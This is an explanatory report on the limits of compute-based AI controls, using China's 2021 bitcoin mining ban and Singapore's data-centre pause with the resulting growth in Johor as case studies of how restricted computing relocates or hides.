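# Limits of compute-based controls on AI development under distributed, hidden or foreign computing

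## What compute controls restrict and what they depend on

Compute-based controls on artificial intelligence are government measures that restrict or monitor compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and developers measure the compute it uses in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, the European Union attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and planning authorities and utilities decide where data centres may be built and how much electricity they may draw.

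Researchers have found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the relation is smooth enough that they speak of scaling laws. Developers have responded by using more compute. *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth in compute used to train frontier language models (those among the most capable of their time) at fivefold a year since 2020. A government that influences who gets large amounts of compute therefore influences who can build such models, and it can act before a model exists.

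Acting early matters because a finished model is much harder to contain. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but may then need only a few to run. The model is also a file that anyone who holds it can copy. A government that waits until after training would have to watch a great many small clusters of connected chips instead of a few enormous ones.

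### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the other things AI developers need because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable by outsiders. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, one of the paper's examples, draws more than 25 megawatts (MW) before networking, storage and cooling. Hardware on that scale needs a building the size of several football fields, a large power supply and permits, and can cost up to several billion dollars. Epoch AI finds such sites through company announcements and news reports, then uses satellite images and permit documents to estimate their power capacity and compute, according to its *Methodology*. Sastry and colleagues concede that this kind of detection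 has limits, since some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial plants, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Images of a building also do not show what its chips are working on.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever possesses one can keep everyone else from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. They are also rivalrous, meaning that while one developer's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Published data and algorithms have neither property, since anybody can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

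Compute is quantifiable in the sense that officials can measure it in agreed units. They can count chips, which they can't do with talent, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Training runs are measurable too, though with more room for error. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compared the FLOP reported by training software with data from hardware counters in the chips, and traced one large discrepancy to a formula in the Megatron-LM training framework that overstated the total about threefold. An error of that size is enough to put a run on the wrong side of a legal threshold, although the hardware counters did expose it.

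Supply chain concentration means that a few companies perform steps that hardly anyone else can. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but design has since become less concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power), and Huawei fills a data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own chips. Fabrication remains more concentrated than design, and Barnett judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

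Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties and rated no other input (data, algorithms or talent) high on any. These ratings are judgements, and several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this as a healthy reason for suspicion in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same paper. In practice, detectability also depends on scale, because twenty thousand chips are hard to hide but twenty are not.

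### Where governments can apply a control

Compute controls can first apply at the site and its electricity supply, where planning authorities, grid operators and energy regulators enforce limits. They must be able to see the building and the load it places on the grid, but they don't need to know anything about AI. This makes the control simple to run but imprecise, because most data centres mix AI with other work.

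Export-control agencies and customs services enforce restrictions on chips. To do this, they must be able to find out who ends up with each chip, including after a resale.

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning them, which creates another point of control. The cloud provider makes the first check, under a regulator's supervision, and between them they must be able to identify the customer and its owner and see how much compute the customer uses. Heim and colleagues point out that data-centre operators already know how many chips of which type a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic. These records give a fair indication of what the chips are being used for, because a cluster that answers users' requests has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model typically reads data stored locally.

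The last point is the training run, where a regulator of AI models enforces duties and needs access to a reliable account of the compute used. In the EU this regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer supplies the account of compute. In a routine example, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports its developers' estimates for each phase of training, which total 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and concludes that the model is far below the EU's threshold for the strictest duties.

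Controls nearer the training run can target AI more precisely, but they require more knowledge of companies' private business. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the verifying, how they would keep the information secure, and whether government access to it would infringe privacy or trade secrets. Metering electricity at a substation raises few of these questions.

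### Converting FLOP into chips and megawatts

Legal thresholds for training come in FLOP, export controls concern chips, and grid connections come in megawatts. Comparing the controls takes a conversion between the three. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the basic formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the same formula and puts the peak of an H100 close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs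 about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computing equipment and, for AI sites in 2023, by a further 1.14 to cover cooling and other building needs. This gives 1.45 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which the table rounds down to 1.4 kW.

| Size of training run | H100-class chips needed for 90 days | Power with overheads |
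|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | 45 MW |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and each assumption can change them. The assumed 40% utilisation is generous. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% in estimating what Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai spend on training, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady operation and 18% including restarts. At 20%, the largest run in the table needs 64,000 chips and 90 MW.

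A longer run, by contrast, needs fewer chips and less power. Ninety days is close to the length of OpenAI's GPT-4 training run, which *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts at 90 to 100 days. A developer short of chips can train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Spreading the 10^26 run over nine months would reduce its requirements to fewer than 11,000 chips and about 15 MW.

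Newer chips lower the figures further. For its Rubin chip, NVIDIA specifies 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and fits 40,000 chips into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip. With utilisation and duration unchanged, 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 chips and 20 MW. In 8-bit arithmetic the same chip peaks at 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If a developer could sustain 40% of that, about 1,800 chips and less than 5 MW would be enough. The European Commission counts operations equally at any precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic reduces the hardware needed without changing the legal total.

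All of these quantities are small compared with what the industry already has. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If every chip worked on one job at the table's rate of utilisation, it would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The Decoder, using Epoch AI's data, reported that world capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The 32,000 chips are roughly 0.2% of that total. Some important models need far less computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations, which about 32 H100s could perform in 90 days.

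### Leakage and how it arises

Leakage is restricted computing that continues beyond a rule's reach, either elsewhere or undetected. Measuring it as a percentage can mislead. Even if governments tracked 99% of those 15 million H100-equivalents, someone who gathered the remaining 150,000 into working clusters could still carry out four simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Barnett likewise argues that tracking a large share offers little reassurance if the untracked remainder is enough for a dangerous model.

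Restricted computing escapes in five ways:

- Relocation: the computing moves to a country or region with looser rules. The developer may build there or rent chips there over a network.
- Own power: the operator generates electricity at the site, so a limit on grid connections no longer binds.
- Concealment: the operator hides the computing, or hides who holds the chips. Smuggled chips belong here, because they may leave no formal records for investigators to follow.
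- Dispersion: a developer spreads one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention.
- Efficiency: better methods and chips reduce the compute, hardware or power that a given capability requires.

On-site power, relocation and dispersion weaken compute controls in different ways. A data centre with its own turbines is as visible as before, and the only change is that the utility loses its leverage over it. Chips moved abroad can still be counted, but a different government has authority over them. Dispersing training across many sites makes it harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across distant sites keeps scaling up, frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. That forecast depends on whether dispersed training can keep pace with the largest single sites.

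Unlike the other problems, efficiency gains weaken compute controls without anyone evading them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years, and at the high end in under seven months. That reduces the number of H100s needed from 32,000 to 3,200, and the smaller cluster is easier to hide, to power privately or to split up. Progress in hardware adds to this effect. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in the energy efficiency of AI chips at roughly 40% a year.

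### Stopping, slowing and making visible

How much a gap in compute controls matters depends on the government's goal. It may want to stop a kind of training altogether, to slow it by making it more expensive or delaying it, or only to know who is training what.

If a developer moves a prohibited run to a neighbouring country whose regulator shares its records, the prohibition has failed, but officials at home know as much as they did before. If the developer instead hides the run in a secret cluster, officials can no longer monitor it. But a measure meant to slow the developer has still partly worked if hiding the run forced it to use fewer chips, pay more for them and finish a year late. A developer can also use on-site turbines to get around grid restrictions meant to slow construction, without concealing anything.

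Rising efficiency also affects bans and monitoring differently. A ban set at a fixed number of FLOP weakens each year as developers become able to train more capable models below the limit. Monitoring can stay useful for longer if the government mainly wants to watch the leading developers. Heim and colleagues argue that, as long as additional compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably come from a small number of developers with a great deal of compute. Erben and colleagues accordingly recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability over time. This approach does little for a regulator worried about a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, which remains dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

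Barnett argues that a government that wants to slow or steer AI with high assurance needs largely the same monitoring as one that wants to halt it, and that only governments content with much lower assurance can manage with less. This is persuasive as a claim about the machinery of enforcement, but the aims still differ greatly in how much failure they can tolerate. A measure that slows developers can lose a tenth of the chips it covers and keep most of its effect, whereas a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP fails if a single developer keeps 32,000 H100s out of its reach for 90 days.

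## China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the largest test so far of whether a state can suppress an energy-intensive kind of computing. China hosted about three quarters of the world's mining in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. By the end of June 2021, most of its miners had switched off. Many machines then restarted abroad, and many others restarted secretly in China.

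Mining is how the bitcoin network confirms payments and issues new coins. Miners' computers guess at a number that meets a condition set by the network, and the first miner to find one adds the next block of transactions to the shared ledger and collects a reward in bitcoin. A miner's expected income depends only on its share of all the guesses, so miners use machines built around chips that do nothing else. The network's hash rate is the combined speed of these machines, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second. A coin sells for the same price wherever it is mined, but electricity, the main running cost, is far cheaper in some places than in others, so miners in China gathered around the coal plants of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and the dams of Sichuan.

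### From provincial power cuts to a national ban

On 21 May 2021 a financial stability committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for action against bitcoin mining and trading. The call takes up half a sentence in gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), an account of a meeting mostly about banks, debt and the exchange rate. According to Bloomberg's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), officials were motivated not only by financial risk but also by their conclusion that bitcoin mining was driving up demand for coal in some regions, and with it illicit and dangerous coal extraction.

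Provinces enforced the ban, mainly by cutting off electricity. Companies in Xinjiang had until 2 p.m. on 9 June to shut down. Forkast reported that one large Chinese mining pool, a service through which miners combine their guesses and share the rewards, lost 36% of its hash rate in a day. Sichuan had been lenient, but on 18 June its planners listed 26 suspected mining companies and ordered the local branch of State Grid, the national utility, to disconnect them within two days, Ye and Feng reported in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. Every other electricity supplier had to check its customers, cut off any miners it found and report back within a week.

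The national ban came last, on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, published a notice it had issued with ten other bodies. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) lists the notice's main terms: no new mines, no electricity from power companies, and no public money. The NDRC would also judge local governments' energy performance partly by whether they kept new mines out, which mattered because some had offered miners cheap power and tax breaks. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) adds that the ban covered small hydropower stations and dedicated lines, so a miner could not lawfully avoid it by buying electricity directly from a dam.

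Mines that were still closing down had to pay a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Sichuan set its surcharge at 2 yuan, when commercial power there cost 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. Courts began to treat mining contracts as void, and one company could not recover the income it lost when its hosting firm let the power fail.

After the large mining sites closed, officials looked for smaller ones. Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) explains that they found the IP addresses exposed when miners' machines connected to mining pools, then traced those addresses to electricity accounts. Jiangsu province found about 4,500 addresses this way, about a fifth of them at public institutions. The reported consumption was 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. If that figure covers all the addresses, it averages 2.4 kilowatts each, less than two H100 chips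 need with overheads.

Enforcement also reached lawful data centres, because miners had often passed off their sites as lawful data centres. In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data-centre operators to check their own sites and their users for mining and to sign a pledge not to take part in it (*关于签署不参与虚拟货币"挖矿"行为信用承诺书的通知*, 2022). Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

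### How much mining survived

Anyone can estimate the bitcoin network's total hash rate from the pace at which new blocks appear, and miners can't distort the estimate by hiding. The hash rate fell by 38% in June 2021, which *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) notes was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, so the shutdown was real. Worldwide, though, the ban set mining back by about half a year. The hash rate recovered from a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June to 194 EH/s, almost its earlier level, by 21 December, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022 (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022).

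Where the machines went is less certain. The Cambridge centre publishes the standard map, which gives these shares of the world total:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The figure of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge builds its map from data supplied by a few large pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry), which record where their miners appear to connect from, so a miner who connects through a server in another country is counted there. On the map, Ireland and Germany together accounted for more than 9% of world mining in August 2021, though Cambridge knows of no significant mines in either country.

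In September 2021, China's recorded hash rate jumped from zero to 30.5 EH/s, or 22.3% of the world total, which is more capacity than miners could have built in a month. Figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also imply that the whole network grew by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, so falls recorded in other countries must have offset around half of China's apparent recovery. The centre thinks it likely that many Chinese miners had kept working all along behind foreign servers, then switched to Chinese ones as the danger seemed to pass, because closer servers reduce the income lost to delay. On that reading, the ban never brought mining near zero, and the revival was partly due to miners doing less to hide their location.

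The ban explains only part of the fall in China's share of bitcoin mining from three quarters to a fifth. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) reported that the share had been shrinking well before the crackdown.

Bitcoin mining in China remained large after the ban. Bitcoin used around 95 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2022, an average of almost 11 gigawatts. If Chinese machines were about as efficient as the rest, China's fifth of the network drew more than 2 gigawatts, about fifty times the power needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. Cambridge's researchers believe that much of this mining took place in small, scattered operations, some using off-grid power.

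More recent figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025, the third-largest in the world. This prompted news reports of a revival, though the share was up only slightly from 13.8% a quarter earlier. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 12.2%, according to Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, which attributes the decline over the year to enforcement in Xinjiang. These estimates combine pool data with machine sales and the use of software like Luxor's, according to Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*. They are hard to check, because Cambridge's 2025 survey of miners had no figure for China, as CoinGeek noted. If the 12.2% estimate is right, China's hashrate is about 115 EH/s, nearly three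 times what Cambridge recorded in January 2022, although newer machines make far more guesses per unit of electricity.

### Kazakhstan and Iran

Kazakhstan, which borders China and had cheap coal power, at first welcomed the miners leaving China. Its electricity consumption rose by 8% in 2021, compared with a usual 1 to 2% a year, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*. The government blamed unregistered mines, which it estimated might be using twice as much electricity as the registered ones, Fortune (2021) reported. Kazakhstan now had trouble controlling unauthorized mining, as China did. President Tokayev complained that the country ranked second in the world for mining but saw practically no financial return from it.

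Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* reported that KEGOC, Kazakhstan's state grid operator, cut miners off from 24 to 31 January 2022. KEGOC's memo went to 196 power companies, according to CoinDesk (2022). On 25 January, a surge on the main north-south transmission line blacked out southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan for about twelve hours. Miners denied causing it, and their association told Neftegaz.RU that KEGOC had stopped supplying them as early as 17 January. Whichever date is right, registered mines should already have been off when the line failed, so they are unlikely to have been the immediate cause. Unregistered mines may well have been running, however, and the regional grid had been overloaded for months.

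The government then tried to shrink the industry and monitor it more closely. It had already started a registry of miners, and it raised their taxes, pursued unregistered miners and later required miners to sell coins through the Astana International Financial Centre, a special economic zone. Kazakh mining peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. By the third quarter of 2026, Philpot put it at about 15 EH/s, which was under 2% of a much larger network and outside the top ten for the first time in years. The government has since changed direction again, with a decree that offers tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining. Evidently, neither the miners who relocate nor the government they left can count on a host country to keep tolerating mining.

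Iran had a different difficulty because it heavily subsidised electricity, which made mining profitable with or without a licence. The state also used the industry to get around sanctions. Cambridge's map shows Iranian mining falling from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 in January 2022, but Iranians, too, had reasons to mask their location. The collapse that Philpot reports, from about 9 EH/s to 2, came in 2026, after American and Israeli strikes damaged the energy system and the grid operator began emergency power cuts. In Venezuela, estimated mining rose by a fifth in one quarter of 2026, although the government had just reaffirmed a total ban. The state owns most of the mining there, and the crackdown falls on private operators.

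### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bitcoin mining is easy to spread across many sites because the machines work independently. Each makes its own guesses and exchanges short messages with a pool over an ordinary internet connection. If the power fails, the owner loses only the income from those hours. A machine starts earning the day it is plugged in, needs hardly any staff, and can be moved by lorry to avoid inspectors.

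Training a large model uses thousands of chips, which normally exchange results at every step over links much faster than the internet, so developers put them in one place. Developers also need steady power for weeks or months, engineers who can keep the job running when chips fail, and enough money to cover all of this before the model earns anything. ChinaTechNews' *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) describes AI data centres competing with miners for the same substations, but with stricter uptime requirements and customers under contract. AI chips are also scarcer than mining machines. A government is much more likely to find one 45-megawatt cluster than 45 megawatts of mining spread over thousands of sheds and offices, so the 2 gigawatts of mining that stayed hidden in China don't show that anyone could hide such a cluster. Governments have this advantage only as long as training needs large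 sites.

Higher electricity prices would affect an AI developer much less than a bitcoin miner. Sichuan's surcharge roughly quadrupled the price miners paid for power, which is ruinous for a business with thin margins. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours, so the same surcharge would add about 190 million yuan, or $30 million. The 32,000 H100s would cost $800 million at $25,000 each, not including the data centre, so a developer would pay the surcharge. Only disconnecting the data centre would stop the run, and that works only if it depends on the grid.

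Inspectors looking for AI training would also lack their best clue to bitcoin mining. Jiangsu could find miners that drew only as much power as a kettle because nearly all miners connected to a few known pools, but a training cluster doesn't need to connect to any similar service. AI also has no public ledger from which outsiders can work out how much computing is being done worldwide. Bitcoin's ledger let researchers see within weeks that mining had fallen by 38%, and within months that it had recovered. If a ban on large training runs drove a tenth of them underground, no comparable public data would show it.

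Forbidden computing is also harder to identify in AI than in mining. The NDRC instructed officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which it wanted to keep, and inspectors can recognise mining machines on sight. AI chips in a data centre, however, might be training a banned model, running a permitted one or forecasting the weather. Shanghai supplemented the mining ban by demanding that operators examine their own users, but AI controls would have to rely mainly on such checks. The developer might also be renting the chips from another country, and so would not need to move any hardware.

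China's ban did not have to stop all bitcoin mining to serve its purpose. The government wanted to save electricity, cut emissions and contain financial risk at home, and removing most of the industry helped with all three, although research cited by the Cambridge centre suggests that the move abroad worsened bitcoin's worldwide carbon footprint. A ban on dangerous AI training could not tolerate the same rate of evasion, because one large enough hidden cluster can defeat it.

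## Singapore's pause on data centres and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore paused the building of new data centres because they were using too much land and electricity. Many developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which had almost no data centres in 2020 but had 1,110 MW of them in operation by mid-2026. This is an example of jurisdiction shopping, which means placing an activity in the country or region whose rules restrict it least. Singapore had never objected to the computing itself, so these companies had nothing to hide, unlike the bitcoin miners who stayed in China and hid behind foreign servers.

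### The pause and the quotas that followed

The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) explained the pause in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), which answered a member of parliament's question about whether there was a moratorium. In five years the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with 768 MW of IT capacity (the power available to the computers themselves), up from 12 with 307 MW in the preceding five years. The government therefore stopped releasing state land for data centres and paused their development on existing state land.

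Existing data centres kept running. By 2021 Singapore had more than 70, with about 1,000 MW of capacity, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions* put their share of national electricity use at around 7%. Since 96% of Singapore's electricity came from natural gas, every new data centre also made the country's climate commitments harder to meet.

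Since 2022 companies have had to compete for a quota of data centre capacity. In the first round, the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the media regulator awarded about 80 MW to four operators (EDB, 2023). The winners were Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out the conditions for the second round, which offered at least 200 MW. A data centre may use no more than 25 units of energy for cooling and other needs for every 100 that reach its computers. At least half its power must come from listed green sources such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen, and the applicant must show wider benefits to Singapore's economy. More than 20 proposals came in. Four operators received 50 MW each in August 2026, and the government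 will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026).

Singapore's digital ministry told parliament in March that the country has no fixed ceiling on data centre capacity (MDDI, 2026). Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 (Lee, *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, 2026). Every operator of a data centre of 3 MW or more will need a licence and must meet efficiency rules. Promises that companies made to win a quota can become licence conditions, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026).

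Singapore's own capacity meanwhile grew to more than 1,600 MW by September 2026. The first quota accounts for at most 80 MW of the increase, and the government had only just awarded the second, so most of the growth probably came from projects approved before the pause.

### Johor's growth

Johor Bahru, the state capital, faces Singapore across about a kilometre of water. Light travels roughly 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so 100 km of cable adds about a millisecond to a round trip, a delay no user of a website or chatbot would notice. Data centres in Johor can also use Singapore's undersea cables and engineers, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by AMRO, a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies.

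The table shows the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield's figures for data centre capacity in Johor. The earlier figures come from its *Asia Pacific Data Centre H1 2024 Update* (2024), and the later ones from *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Entries marked "about" are derived from the consultancy's totals and growth rates.

| Date | In operation (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Planned (MW) |
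|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 94 | no figure | no figure |
| Mid-2024 | 231 | about 800 | about 900 |
| End of 2025 | about 900 | 315 | about 2,090 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 |

Other counts are much higher. Cushman & Wakefield counted 3,088 MW under construction or planned in mid-2026, including planned projects only if an operator had committed to them and announced them. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) put the pipeline at 8,542 MW that August. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,500 MW of capacity for 2024, which must include unfinished sites, since AMRO gives 397 MW of existing supply for that year. According to EdgeProp.my's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*, the Malaysian government has said that finished data centres draw only about half the power they declare. A regulator who estimated Johor's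 compute from announced megawatts would get a figure several times too high.

Epoch AI estimates that a single campus, built by the operator DayOne at Nusajaya, has 473 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 584,000 H100s, up from 34,000 at the end of 2024. That capacity is about eighteen times what a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs, and the campus has more power than Singapore's two quotas combined.

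Johor's data centres mostly serve large foreign technology companies. DC Byte, a market research firm, says operators there build to suit particular tenants, including ByteDance and the Singaporean internet company SEA. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have also invested in Johor. Malaysia offers new data-centre companies a choice between a tax allowance worth 60% or 100% of their capital spending and a reduced tax rate of 10% or 15%. AMRO found that Malaysia's average electricity tariff was the lowest of Southeast Asia's five main economies.

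### How much of the growth the pause caused

AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, calls Johor the overwhelming beneficiary of Singapore's pause and puts the gain at $35 billion. AMRO lists the pause as one of several causes of Johor's growth, along with cheap power, plentiful water, low earthquake risk and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. The timing supports AMRO's account, since Johor had only 94 MW in operation in 2023, the year after the pause ended, and most of its growth came during the worldwide AI boom.

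By a rough estimate, Singapore's restrictions might explain between a quarter and a half of the 1,700 MW or so of data-centre capacity running or under construction in Johor by mid-2026. Before the pause, Singapore was approving about 150 MW a year. At that rate it would have approved about 460 MW during the three years of the pause, which is perhaps how much the pause alone displaced. Between 2019 and 2026 it would have approved about 1,075 MW, but it allocated 280 MW, so the pause and quotas together displaced perhaps 800 MW. The true share could be higher, because Singapore's approvals had been accelerating, or lower, because some of the displaced projects will have gone elsewhere or been abandoned.

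Johor's lead over the Klang Valley, the region around Kuala Lumpur, probably owes much to its proximity to Singapore. In 2024 Johor's 12 data centres had 397 MW of capacity, while the Klang Valley's 37 had 107 MW. The Klang Valley has hosted data centres since the 1990s and offers the same national tax incentives, and cheap power and rising demand should have helped both regions. Suitable land may also have contributed to Johor's lead.

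Johor's proximity to Singapore would have been valuable even without the pause, because Singapore lacks the room and power for campuses on the scale of Johor's. Johor's running, unfinished and planned data centres total 4,198 MW, equal to 30% of Singapore's generating capacity. The pause may mainly have hastened a move that these shortages would have forced anyway. By 2026, Johor had "clearly moved beyond being a spillover market", according to a manager at the property firm JLL quoted in NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026).

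### Johor's own limits

Johor soon faced shortages like Singapore's. By December 2024 data centres had applied for more than 11,000 MW of power, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Officials in Johor rejected around 30% of the applications submitted between June and October that year, largely because operators had not shown they would use resources sustainably. AMRO expected a new electricity tariff in July 2025 to raise data centres' bills by 10 to 14%. In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day. Residents in the south of the state later held Malaysia's first protests against a data-centre complex.

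Water remains the most contested issue. In October 2026 a federal minister warned that states sometimes approve projects without considering their water supply, according to Alhadjri (2026), in *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*. The following month Johor's chief minister told critics that 19 data centres had asked for 73 million litres of treated water a day and that the state had approved 21 million, about 1% of its output (Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026)). Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) reported that the state also denied data centres were to blame for falling reservoir levels.

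These limits save water without necessarily reducing compute. AMRO estimates that 100 MW of data centres need about 4.2 million litres a day, so the approved amount of water would cool only about 500 MW, less than half of what Johor has in operation. The gap is probably due partly to unused capacity and partly to better cooling. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that it uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed-circuit cooling system. Capacity under construction in Johor nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, after the ban on the most water-intensive designs, and tenants took new space almost as soon as it opened.

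Some demand is moving on to Thailand. Planned capacity there rose by 193% in the first half of 2025, compared with 70% in Malaysia, according to w.media's *Thailand surged 200%, Malaysia 70% in planned capacity in H1 2025* (2025). A year later Thailand had 859 MW under construction, more than Johor. Cushman & Wakefield describes Thailand and Indonesia as taking overflow from established hubs. But Malaysia's own pipeline is still growing, so its limits can explain only part of Thailand's growth. Indonesia's Batam island is also close to Singapore, but proximity alone is not enough to repeat Johor's growth. AMRO notes that investors in Indonesia face a complicated approval process and delays to tax exemptions.

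### When relocation is cheap

Singapore's pause redirected only new investment. The country's existing data centres stayed where they were, whereas China's bitcoin miners could take their machines abroad. A company can choose freely between countries before it builds, but it loses most of that freedom afterwards. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Nusajaya campus at $17.9 billion. A host government can raise tariffs or tighten water rules on a site that expensive with little risk that the owner will leave, although the next investor may go elsewhere.

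Relocating computing by building new data centres is also slow. Bitcoin's hash rate recovered within six months of China's crackdown, whereas Johor had only 94 MW four years after Singapore's pause began. A government that wants to delay AI development could benefit somewhat from such a lag, but probably less now that Johor has an established industry. Johor added more than 212 MW in the first half of 2026, enough for more than four simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

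How far computing can move depends on the kind of work. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts from industry, policy and research for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study of where cloud companies keep their AI chips. They explained that voice assistants and similar services suffer when the server is too far from the user, while developers could usually send training jobs to the United States without much loss of performance. Training, which most compute controls target, is therefore easier to move abroad. Data law can prevent some of it from moving, because certain European organisations want to train models on data that may not leave Europe.

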